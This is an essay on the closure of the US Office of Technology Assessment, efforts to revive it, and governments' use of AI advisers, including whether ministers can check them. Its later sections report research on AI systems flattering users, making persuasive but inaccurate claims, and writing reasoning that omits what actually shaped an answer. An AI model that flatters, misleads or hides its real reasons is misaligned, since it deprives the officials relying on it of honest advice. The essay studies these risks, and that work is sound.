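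An error rate that sounds tolerable can do a lot of harm when an agency tests everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of an agency's 1,000 employees have leaked something, and that the polygraph is right 90% of the time about both liars and honest people. Nine of the leakers fail the test, but so do 99 of the 990 honest employees, so 11 of every 12 people who fail have done nothing wrong. A member of Congress with no training in psychology can follow this reasoning and put it to an official at a hearing.

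Congress imposed a temporary moratorium on the administration's plan while it considered the evidence. It drew on OTA's findings again when it wrote the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which generally stops private employers from using lie detectors on their staff. The act exempts government employers, including the agencies whose plans had led Congress to consult OTA.

An assessment could be useful without changing the outcome. In 1980 Congress considered making manufacturers add chemical markers to explosives so that police could trace a bomb from its debris. The manufacturers said the markers would be expensive and wouldn't work. OTA found the markers could help the police, but it also found real problems with safety and cost. Congress decided against the markers, as the manufacturers had wanted, but it no longer had to rely on the manufacturers' claims to make that decision.

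### Charges of bias, delay and duplication

OTA made enemies when it doubted one of President Ronald Reagan's favourite programmes, the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 it published a study of the plan by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of putting the political aim of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed the study's accuracy. OTA's director asked three other analysts to review it, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

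In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House as a Democrat, said OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. A senator who knew no physics could not settle the dispute by counting experts, since each side could say the other's experts had made up their minds beforehand. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, which fits Holt's account, though the end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason to build it.

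OTA's choice of subjects gave Republicans a better reason for suspicion. Democrats controlled the House throughout OTA's working life until 1995, so they chaired the House committees that asked for assessments. Even if every report was fair, the list of subjects would have leaned towards what Democrats wanted to know. In *Fat City* (1980), the journalist Donald Lambro complained that many of the studies dealt with Senator Edward Kennedy's special concerns, though he also claimed that they always agreed with Kennedy's views. Richard Sclove, who wanted ordinary citizens to take part in technology assessment, later argued that OTA's approach hid the value judgements in framing any study.

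The complaint about delay was stronger. A full assessment could take 18 months or longer, and Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee in 1995, said that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. OTA also gave briefings and testimony and wrote shorter papers, and in its early years some critics had complained that it did too many short analyses. A report that is late for one bill may still be in time for another, as the polygraph study was, but that is little help to a member who has to vote next week.

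Other bodies that studied science did different work from the OTA, although critics accused it of duplication. The General Accounting Office mostly audited programmes, and the Congressional Research Service mostly used existing research to answer members' questions. The National Academies, a group of private bodies that advise the government, usually looked for a consensus on what Congress should do. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that many members don't want to be told what to do and would rather have a reliable account of their options.

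### The votes of 1995

The Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 had promised to make it smaller. On 21 June Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the bill that funds Congress, told the House that the occasion was important "in a symbolic sense", because Congress would apply to itself the restraint it meant to impose on the rest of the government. By his figures in the Congressional Record (1995), the bill made up only 0.12% of the federal budget. The bill gave OTA no money, and it also got rid of a warehouse, a parking lot and a subsidised service that flew flags over the Capitol for constituents.

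Closing OTA would save about one dollar in every 70,000 that the government spent. But that saving was about a seventh of the $155 million that the bill cut from the previous year's spending, and the closure let members say they had abolished a whole agency.

Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who had run the Corning glass company, tried to save a smaller version. His amendment would have cut OTA's budget by about a third, to $15 million, removed 50 of its 190 jobs, and moved the rest into the Library of Congress, to which CRS belongs. A vote on 21 June ended in a dispute over procedure, so the House voted again the next day. Packard warned that the plan would take $16.5 million from the Library and leave a quarter of its new holdings uncatalogued, and said that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed it. The House still passed the amendment by 220 votes to 204, according to the Congressional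 Record, with about 30 Republicans joining nearly all the Democrats.

The Senate Appropriations Committee opposed the transfer because it thought merging the two bodies would substantially harm CRS. On 20 July Senator Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, offered an amendment to keep OTA, but the Senate set it aside, 54 to 45. A week later, negotiators from the two chambers met to reconcile their bills and agreed to close the office. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that the negotiators shared Democratic Senator Harry Reid's view that OTA was "a luxury" Congress could no longer afford.

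OTA closed on 29 September. The day before, Houghton thanked its staff of more than 200 on behalf of the House (*In Memoriam*, 1995). Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen OTA by appointing a board and approving funding.

### Why this agency?

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that an agency serving all of Congress has good reason not to take sides, because many committees and two parties share power there. In his view, neutrality protected OTA from enemies but won it few committed defenders, since members on both sides of a dispute could use its reports.

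The simpler explanation is that the new majority needed a symbol of thrift. Packard's speeches support this. He told the House that OTA had "done a good job" and had good professionals, which suggests he didn't think the agency was corrupt or useless. Democrats also felt the pressure to cut. Lee Hamilton voted for Houghton's amendment on 22 June, but less than a week later he told his constituents in *Congressional Reform* (Hamilton 1995) that the bill's cuts to Congress's support agencies were "worthwhile reforms".

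The need for a symbol explains why Congress wanted to close something, but not why it chose OTA. The same House bill kept the budgets of CRS and the Congressional Budget Office level, and both were as neutral as OTA, so neutrality alone can't have been the deciding weakness. The number of members who would miss the agency probably mattered more. Any member can ask CRS a question, and Congress uses the Congressional Budget Office's estimates whenever it writes a budget. OTA took its requests mainly from committee chairs, so most members could do without it for years. The House had not formally appointed its six members to OTA's board that year, so OTA lacked some of the people with most reason to defend it.

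The two explanations therefore work best together. Republicans wanted to close an agency, and closing OTA would inconvenience few of them. Bimber's account is weakest in its claim about enemies, since Helms and Heritage had been attacking OTA for years. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* gave the belief that OTA was biased as the most significant reason Republicans opposed bringing it back. Packard may have left this belief out of politeness, because he wanted to win the debate.

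### What Congress lost

In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half called OTA "very" useful and nobody called it "not useful." These favorable ratings may overstate its value, because the service cost the staff's offices nothing and people can find a report useful because it supports what they already meant to do.

Members of Congress continued to use OTA's reports after the office closed. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and the Senate, and five people died. At a hearing that November, members cited a 1993 OTA report on weapons of mass destruction, which had estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington in the right weather could kill up to three million people. Congress still had all of OTA's reports, but it no longer had a team it could ask to update the figures or study technologies that appeared after 1995.

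We can't measure the loss by comparing the laws Congress passed before and after OTA closed, because the same Congress also cut its committee staff and GAO, party control had just changed, and the internet soon gave every office far more information. OTA's effects were hard to see even while it was open. Vary Coates wrote in The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* that its reports only occasionally had a clear, identifiable impact. A comparison of laws can also miss improvements in the reasons for a decision. Congress might well have rejected the explosives markers without OTA, but with it members had better grounds for their decision.

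### GAO takes over some of the work

Packard had said that GAO and CRS "can do the same thing as OTA", but over the next quarter of a century they did much less technology assessment than OTA had. Congress first asked GAO to try a technology assessment in the funding act for 2002, which allowed up to $500,000 for it. GAO studied the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints, at the border, with help from 35 outside experts. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 GAO technology assessments from 2002 to April 2020, which is less than one a year. This is fairly strong evidence against the charge that OTA duplicated the work of GAO and CRS, although budgets also limited what GAO could do.

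In January 2019 GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff. It had grown to more than 100 by June 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Its staff also audit federal science programmes and write guides to good practice, so they can't give all their time to assessments. The team also has no board of members from both parties to choose its subjects.

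Congress also commissioned a review of its science advice from the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that studies how government works. The 2019 report recommended that GAO do more technology assessment and that CRS give more quick answers and personal advice. It also proposed a small new office under a congressional science adviser, who would help committees recruit people able to use the advice. This was sensible, because a committee won't gain much from more technical reports if it has nobody who can read them. The reviewers also heard requests for a standing list of experts whom congressional offices could call, according to the American Institute of Physics.

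The review's panel never evaluated whether to bring OTA back, so supporters of GAO's team should be careful about citing the review as a verdict against OTA. The panel thought Congress had already made its preference for GAO clear. One member, Michael McCord, testified that reviving OTA would not be a terrible idea, but that Congress had chosen not to for 25 years and might not keep supporting a revived office. He was judging whether a new office would survive, not whether Congress needs one.

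### Germany and Britain

Several European parliaments copied OTA and kept their versions. The Bundestag has had a technology assessment office since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and the Bundestag's research committee decides what it studies. The parties normally try to agree on the subjects, which makes it harder to dismiss a report as the majority's project. The office can still work quickly. Transformer reports that Germany was among the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after the launch of ChatGPT.

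Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology opened in 1989 with money from donations, and Parliament later took over the cost. MPs, peers and outside scientists sit on its board. It is best known for briefings of about four pages, which its staff write after interviewing experts and then send to outside reviewers. A member can read one on the way to a debate, which was seldom possible with an OTA assessment. But four pages leave little room to explain why engineers disagree about a flood estimate.

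Neither office has OTA's statutory right to information from the executive. They mainly supply technical knowledge, and members must get official information by other means, such as a committee of inquiry. Neither has faced a new majority that had promised to shrink the legislature's own staff, so their survival doesn't prove that their design is better than OTA's. They may also have survived because they are small and cheap, and closing them would save little.

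### The 2026 bill

Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to revive OTA. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for it, but the final act left the money out. That year Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to rename and reform the office, and he tried again in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 version died in committee.

His latest attempt is H.R. 10946, which he introduced on 29 October 2026 with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. It would amend the 1972 act and rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology. MeriTalk describes the bill's main provisions, several of which answer complaints about the old office. Any member or committee could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to respond within 14 calendar days. The board would have to balance the full assessments it undertakes between the two parties' requests as far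 as practicable, and publish a yearly report from the director on how the requests were divided. The office would also coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating work.

The right of every member to ask for help may be the most important change, because it would give far more members a reason to defend the office, but it could also bring in more requests than the office could handle. The bill gives no figure for funding, and FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* puts the most recent request at $6 million. At an assumed $200,000 per employee, that would pay for 30 people. If each of the 535 members of Congress asked four questions a year, every employee would have to answer about 71, or more than one a week, before anyone started on a full assessment. OTA's last full budget would be worth about $45 million today, and the policy analyst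 Zach Graves told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million.

The bill's sponsors introduced it with about two months of the Congress left. If it has not become law when the Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and they will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which they won in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most of the sponsors are Democrats, so the bill may do better in the new Congress. But if Democrats revive the office with few Republican votes, Republicans will find it easy to call it biased from the start, and to close it when they next win.

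## AI advisers compared with permanent officials

While Congress debates whether to pay for a new office of human experts, governments have been giving AI to the officials ministers already depend on. In 2025, 27% of British civil servants who answered a government-wide survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*. The United Arab Emirates has gone further by giving its ministers AI advisers.

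### Humphrey

In January 2025 the British government announced a set of AI tools for civil servants. It named them Humphrey, after the permanent secretary who outmanoeuvres his minister in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. Global Government Forum's *Yes, civil servant* lists five tools. Consult sorts responses to government consultations by theme, Minute transcribes and summarises meetings, Lex searches the law, and Parlex searches parliamentary debates. Redbox, which has since closed, let officials use commercial language models on documents they uploaded.

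The best evidence concerns Consult, which sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Its labels matched those of at least one of two groups of human reviewers 83% of the time, while the two groups matched each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to find a match. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of labels are identical. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and they scored 0.74 against each other. The gap is smaller on this measure, but Consult still did at least as well as a person.

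Experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The minister Lord Vallance reported in a written answer that reviewing Consult's themes took a median of 23 seconds per response in an earlier Scottish consultation (Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025)). At that pace, experts could check about 3,400 responses in 22 hours, or 7% of the total. The team also read stakeholder organisations' responses in detail, but a resident with an unusual argument would have depended mostly on Consult to file it under the right theme.

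The published figures for the other tools mainly measure time saved. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 20,000 civil servants, users reported saving 26 minutes a day (Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Copilot AI saves civil service hours of admin work*). The Department for Business and Trade studied 1,000 of its own staff and also found that Copilot saved most of them time, but found no evidence of higher productivity (Civil Service World's *Copilot*). Neither result shows whether ministers got better advice.

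The government retired Redbox in 2025, after more than 6,000 officials had used it, because departments could by then buy assistants such as Copilot (*Building better government*). In July 2026, Andy Burnham's reorganisation put the Cabinet Office in charge of both AI policy and the adoption of AI across the public sector (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). His new AI Taskforce reports to both the AI minister and the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service (Tech.eu, *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches*, 2026). The most senior permanent official therefore has a say over tools that ministers might use to check permanent officials.

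### Summaries and drafts

DBT and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran separate versions of Redbox and published official records that differ on how much a summary matters. DSIT's *Redbox* says the tool had no role in any decision-making process. DBT's *Redbox* accepts that the outputs "may influence and shape the decision-making process" through the information they select. DBT's account is more convincing, because whatever a summary omits is unlikely to reach the minister.

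Rules on drafting tend to be stricter. Several Irish departments forbid staff to generate official documents with AI, though some allow it for first drafts, according to The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026). The Department of Enterprise also lets staff use AI to support decisions if they make their own value judgements and take full responsibility. A ban on generated documents controls the wording more than the reasoning, because an official could ask a chatbot which option to recommend and still comply by writing the memo herself.

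Drafting also attracts more attention. In November 2026, photographs appeared to show one of Burnham's aides asking ChatGPT to make part of a speech a little more emotional, although no policy depended on the answer. Downing Street said that the aide had only wanted feedback and that the speech did not use the suggestions (EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026)).

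In the United States, the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, opened a platform called USAi in 2025 that gives agencies access to several companies' models. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting unit, had already introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool", which it hoped to use to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules, according to *AI in Government*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security. Schneier and Sanders call AI used this way an agent of people with a partisan agenda. A cabinet secretary could get a list of rules to repeal from such a tool, but the people who set it up had already decided that about half should go.

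### Forecasts and recommendations

Forecasting is a smaller part of the AI use that governments report. The Decoder described one use of Parlex as a "parliamentary vibe check", in which the tool looks for likely objections from the government's own MPs. Parlex has more than 700 active users, but that figure doesn't measure how often its predictions come true. Ministers could check this fairly easily by comparing a forecast of a rebellion with the vote a few weeks later, though testing a forecast of floods would take much longer.

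The clearest case of AI that makes recommendations comes from the United Arab Emirates, where ministers are not elected politicians. In September 2026 its government launched a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 AI assistants, which analyse policies and laws, assess their effects and give ministers recommendations (Khaleej Times, *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making*, 2026). The cabinet also approved a system for issuing decisions with the support of AI agents, which may make advising harder to distinguish from deciding. These details come from the government's own announcement. Six weeks later, a ministerial council was still discussing how to connect ministries to FedAI, the national system for AI agents (WAM, *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI*, 2026), so the advisers may have had little official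 information to work with.

Some politicians consult ordinary chatbots. Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT for policy advice while he was Britain's technology secretary. His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used a chatbot for ministerial business, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. A public chatbot can give politicians technical knowledge, but it has no official information unless they type it in, which discloses it to the company that runs the chatbot.

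An AI system can have a government title without being an adviser. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a chatbot called Diella as a minister and said it would take charge of public procurement. Until then, Diella had helped citizens use a government website. The earlier job was a public service and the new one was to make decisions, so neither was advising a politician. Kyle's chatbot had no title but was closer to being an AI adviser.

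### Point by point

The table compares Weber's career official with a language model that can search a department's files.

| | Permanent official | AI adviser | Basis for the claim about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of knowledge | Expert in one field or in administration | Some knowledge of nearly every field | Evidence, though reliability varies |
| Official information | Has the files and hears what nobody writes down | Has only what someone uploads or connects | Evidence from official records |
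| Memory across ministers | Long, but lost when she changes jobs | As long as the searchable records | Mostly reasoning |
| Speed | Hours to weeks | Seconds to hours | Evidence for sorting and summarising |
| Career and loyalty | Wants promotion and may favour her department | No career, but may favour its supplier or flatter its user | Some evidence of flattery, otherwise reasoning |
| Anonymity | Her advice normally stays private | Chats leave records that others may read | Evidence for some systems |
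| Objection | Must object, then obey | Depends on training and instructions | Reasoning |
| Instruction and replacement | Minister directs her but cannot easily remove her | Supplier, department and user all shape it, and the supplier can withdraw it | Evidence about suppliers, otherwise reasoning |
| Answering for errors | Minister in public, official through her career | The official who uses it, and the minister | Evidence about rules, not about how they work in a scandal |

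An AI adviser's clearest advantages are breadth and speed, but officials can get the same benefits by using AI themselves. UA.News' *AI saved Japanese civil servants 110 minutes weekly* reports that about 180,000 civil servants can use the government AI platform Gennai, and that survey respondents said it helped them gain technical knowledge faster. So a minister who learns some hydrology from a chatbot may not catch up with an engineer who uses the same one.

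An AI adviser's memory of a department depends on how well officials keep records. In a survey of Australian government agencies, 87% used AI but only 15% used it to manage their information. Their digital holdings had more than doubled in a year (IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work*). A veteran official may remember why the department dropped a scheme when the file records only that it did.

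Weber thought officials' interest in their own power made them slant their advice. Software has no career to advance, so it lacks that motive. But in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) point out that the state controls officials partly through promotion, dismissal and the law, which works because people care about what happens to them. These controls don't work on an AI adviser, because it has nothing to lose. Schmitz and Bryson would therefore keep people answerable for whatever the system does, and make sure those people can verify that it works.

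That is already the rule for Britain's AI tools. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) observe in *From Redbox to DBT Assist* that an official who puts an AI summary into advice for a minister has her own name on that advice. She is responsible for mistakes made by a system she neither built nor chose.

Suppliers have some of the influence that Weber attributed to officials. In 2025 Consult, Lex and Parlex all ran on OpenAI's models, according to News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*. A government can replace a model far more easily than a civil service. But until it does, a minister who compares answers from two tools may be getting both from the same model, which gives her little independent expertise to check the advice against. Departments also decide how good a model to provide. Draft British guidance in September 2026 advised officials to match the tool to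 the task, for example by using Gemini Flash instead of Gemini Pro (LB.ua's *Британський уряд закликав чиновників "не дякувати" штучному інтелекту* (2026)). It also urged them to limit their use of AI, and the AI minister soon ordered changes to the guidance, according to Koopman's *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (2026).

The most serious loss in replacing human officials with AI may be their ability to object. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, imagines a new executive that wants to turn a regulator against its opponents while appearing to obey the law. In an ordinary agency, the executive has to persuade many officials, some of whom may refuse or talk to the press. If the agency relies on AI to review its decisions, the executive can keep revising each one until it passes. This argument is theoretical, and AI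 companies train their models to refuse some requests. But then the company decides what the adviser will refuse, and the adviser may give the same answer in every department.

AI can also find fault with officials' work. DBT's successor to Redbox includes a Submissions Checker, which looks for unclear arguments and thin evidence in advice before it goes to ministers. One policy adviser called it "an independent pair of eyes". An official can use its comments to correct a bad argument, but if her estimate of the river's flow is wrong, she may only make the case for it more persuasive.

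### A new minister's first week

Suppose a new environment minister inherits the flood wall plan and an AI system that can search the department's files. She asks it for a two-page summary of the plan and any objections from other departments. The next day she asks for the first estimate and final bill for every wall the same engineers have costed in the past fifteen years. She finds that the final bills were on average 30% higher than the estimates.

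Her predecessor would have needed officials to compile that table. On Wednesday she can ask her engineers why this estimate should be better than the others. If the system helps her understand more of her files and answers correctly, her officials' view should prevail less often, as in the model of formal and real authority.

On Thursday she asks whether anyone has reported damage to the old embankment, and the system finds no such report. It may not have searched every file. DBT's version of Redbox split documents into short passages and gave the language model those closest in meaning to the question. DSIT's version ignored pictures, so it would have missed a photograph of the crack, and it could also lose tables and footnotes.

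The inspector's report may also be in an archive that nobody has connected to the AI system. The department could have good reasons for this, such as a contractor's trade secrets or a security classification, or its technical staff may not have done the work yet. If the minister's predecessor was from another party, the system could search the previous government's papers for her officials but not for her.

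The less the system can search, the less she should conclude from finding nothing. Suppose she first puts the chance that the embankment has a crack at 20%, and inspectors report nine cracks out of ten. If the system can find every report, a search that finds none lowers the chance to about 2%. If it can find only half of them, the chance is still about 12%, though the answer on her screen is the same.

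The minister therefore depends less on the plan's author and more on whoever decides which files the system can search. Her officials may also be able to see what she asks. DBT kept a copy of every exchange with Redbox, and some senior managers could get permission to read these copies. DSIT designed its version so that even administrators could not see what users entered. A minister who doubts her permanent secretary's advice would prefer DSIT's arrangement.

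She can ask for a list of the archives that the system cannot search, with the reason for each, and have someone outside the department review it. Since the department would write the list, she should also search for a document she knows about from another source, such as an inspection report that the town council received. If the system can't find it, she should telephone the inspector.

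## Whether a non-expert can check an AI adviser

The new minister could settle the question of the cracked embankment by phoning the inspector, but most of what an AI adviser tells her is harder to check. Suppose she asks it whether the engineers fitted the right curve to the gauge readings, and it replies in two clear pages that they did. She couldn't have written those pages herself, but she can look up the sources, ask for reasons, rephrase the question, consult a second system, or wait and compare the advice with what happens. As with a human adviser, each of these tests the advice only if bad advice would have led to a different result.

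### How far people defer

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 South Korean employees who had to choose investments for a workplace pension. An AI system had produced an aggressive recommendation and a conservative one from the same information about the products, and each participant saw one of the two at random. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. If one had put 80% of the money in shares and the other 40%, the two groups would have ended up about 15 percentage points apart. Participants clearly didn't just copy the advice, but because it was assigned at random, differences in the products or the participants don't explain the gap.

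Officials have shown more resistance, though it has not always been useful. In Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people to judge teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A later round with civil servants did not find this bias, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them wary.

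*‘Just like I thought’* describes a similar pattern among Dutch police officers who used a mock version of software that recommends where to look for crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition. Labelling advice as AI seems to matter little in itself. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) replots data from 2022 in which people changed their beliefs in much the same way whether researchers had labelled the advice human or AI.

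A police officer relying on intuition will notice a recommendation that clashes with experience but miss a mistake that fits it. The minister has no intuition about flood curves, so she can't make even this imperfect check on them. She does have firm views about spending, so she will probably look hardest at the answers that cost money.

Most government guidance relies on a person to review the AI system's output. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Germany and Switzerland, objects in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* that an official who skims the output and approves it has technically met that requirement.

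### Checking the sources

The minister can catch an invented report or a misquoted figure by looking up the sources. She will struggle if there are too many sources to look up, and AI systems are persuasive because they make a large number of claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had picked the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the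 debaters did.

The systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had since practised against it. The restricted version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and the unrestricted one about 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

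Producing more claims can also make a model less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But with that instruction, only 62% of claims from one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of saying more.

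Suppose the minister's two pages contain 37 claims, of which seven are wrong, and she looks up five at random. She has about a 67% chance of finding at least one error, and finding one should make her distrust the rest. If only one claim is wrong, the one about the gauge readings, her chance of finding it is 14%. She should therefore look up the claims that would change her decision, even if that leaves 30 unchecked. Even with accurate sources, this check will not reveal a doubt that the system left out.

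These experiments may exaggerate the danger to a minister. The researchers told the systems to persuade, while she would ask hers for an assessment, although whoever writes its instructions could tell it to do both. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). An average shift of 12.9 points shrank to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that would not help a minister who has to sign by the next evening.

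A non-expert who asked an AI adviser for shorter answers would have fewer claims to check, but she would still need to look them up. AlgorithmWatch mentions research in which telling chatbots to be concise led to more inaccuracies.

### Asking for reasons

When the minister asks for reasons, she may find a contradiction or an assumption she can judge, such as whether the answer allows for wetter winters. She may also get reasons that sound right but have no basis.

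Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models the details of 15 Romanian law proposals. They asked each model five times for the most likely official justification and compared the answers with the real memoranda. The three best models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5 for closeness. The models did well on routine bills, such as those that put a European Union directive into national law, but for proposals with unusual political origins they wrote plausible justifications that had no foundation. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, often chose the right type of argument but gave a wrong article number or date.

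The test was small, an AI model did the scoring, and both researchers work for a company called GuidingAI. The models also had to guess the reasons from the proposals, whereas a minister's system might have the sponsor's papers. But the test shows why a fluent justification is poor evidence by itself, since the models could write one whether or not they had anything to base it on.

A model's stated reasons do not always reveal what produced its answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before they reply. In 2025 Anthropic tested this reasoning in its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the hint appeared in the written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Anthropic has since replaced that model, and the figure may not hold for newer ones. If it does, a minister who mentions in her question that she favours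 the wall might get an answer shaped by that remark without seeing the remark among the stated reasons.

People also give reasons that are not their real ones, but a minister can ask an official's colleagues what the official said at the time. Explanations may do little to make users more careful, since adding them had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust in the recommendations.

### Asking again in other words

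AlgorithmWatch ran small tests with the kind of request an official might write. In one, a policy analyst asked an AI for replies to two politicians' offices, which had both asked what the evidence on regulating AI most strongly supported. The reply to Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, favoured strong regulation with "medium" confidence. The reply to Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, favoured caution about sweeping regulation, also with medium confidence. The two emails also described different worries, so the politicians' names alone may not have caused the reversal. In other cases, AlgorithmWatch found that such changes made no difference.

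In another test, a model rated the same argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the request attributed it to a university institute, and at 0.58 when the request attributed it to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. The model rated the argument lower because the source was an unlikely one. Many people would draw the opposite conclusion, because an opponent of nuclear power who argues for it has presumably found the case convincing.

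A minister who tries two or three wordings will notice reversals like these and learn that the system has no settled answer. Rewording the question will not reveal an error that appears in every answer. If the system has learned a mistaken rule about flood curves, it may repeat the mistake however politely or sceptically she asks.

Rewording should also help against models' tendency to flatter their users. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured both the flattery and its effect on decisions. They gave 1,500 people a series of tasks from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and supporting or opposing a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann then randomly assigned them to decide alone, after a chat with an ordinary AI system, or after a chat with one instructed to be more flattering.

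The ordinary system did flatter users, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported their leaning than one that opposed it. Yet chatting with it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made their answers slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that people would move further apart. The extra-flattering system weakened the benefit, but its users still ended up no further apart than people who had decided alone.

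Conlon and Schwardmann think the chats contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found similar levels of flattery on average, with no clear rise over time. This is reassuring for someone who would otherwise trust her first thought. But a minister could instead ask an official, who might have raised more of the objections, and the experiment did not compare AI advice with an official's.

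The minister can recover some of the missing objections by taking a minute to ask again as if she leaned the other way. Suppose the system raises any given argument 75% of the time when the argument supports the user's leaning and 46% of the time when it opposes that leaning, rates that fit the experiment's averages. She favours the wall, so she has a 46% chance of hearing a particular argument against it. If the two answers were independent, asking again as an opponent of the wall would raise her chance of hearing that argument at least once to about 86%. Two answers from one model are not really independent, so the true gain will be smaller.

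### Consulting a second system

If two systems disagree, the minister knows which point to take to a hydrologist. Their agreement is weaker evidence than she might think, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Suppose each system gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. An answer they agree on is wrong about 1% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but about 6% of the time if they share half of their mistakes. In government, two systems may share all their mistakes, since several of the British tools ran on one company's models.

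In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on imports from many countries, and observers worked out a formula that would produce the tariff rates. AlgorithmWatch reports that when people asked several chatbots how to solve trade deficits, the chatbots gave this formula but warned that it was extremely simplistic. Nobody can prove that officials got it from a chatbot. But an official who had checked one chatbot's answer by asking another could easily have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

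Political slant is another error that systems may share. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen gave widely used models a Danish news outlet's test for matching voters with candidates. All the models came out at or to the left of the centre, according to the university's *Researchers* (2026), which adds that colleagues in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands had similar results. When the researchers asked chatbots to choose parties for fictional voters, the chatbots recommended some parties far more often than others.

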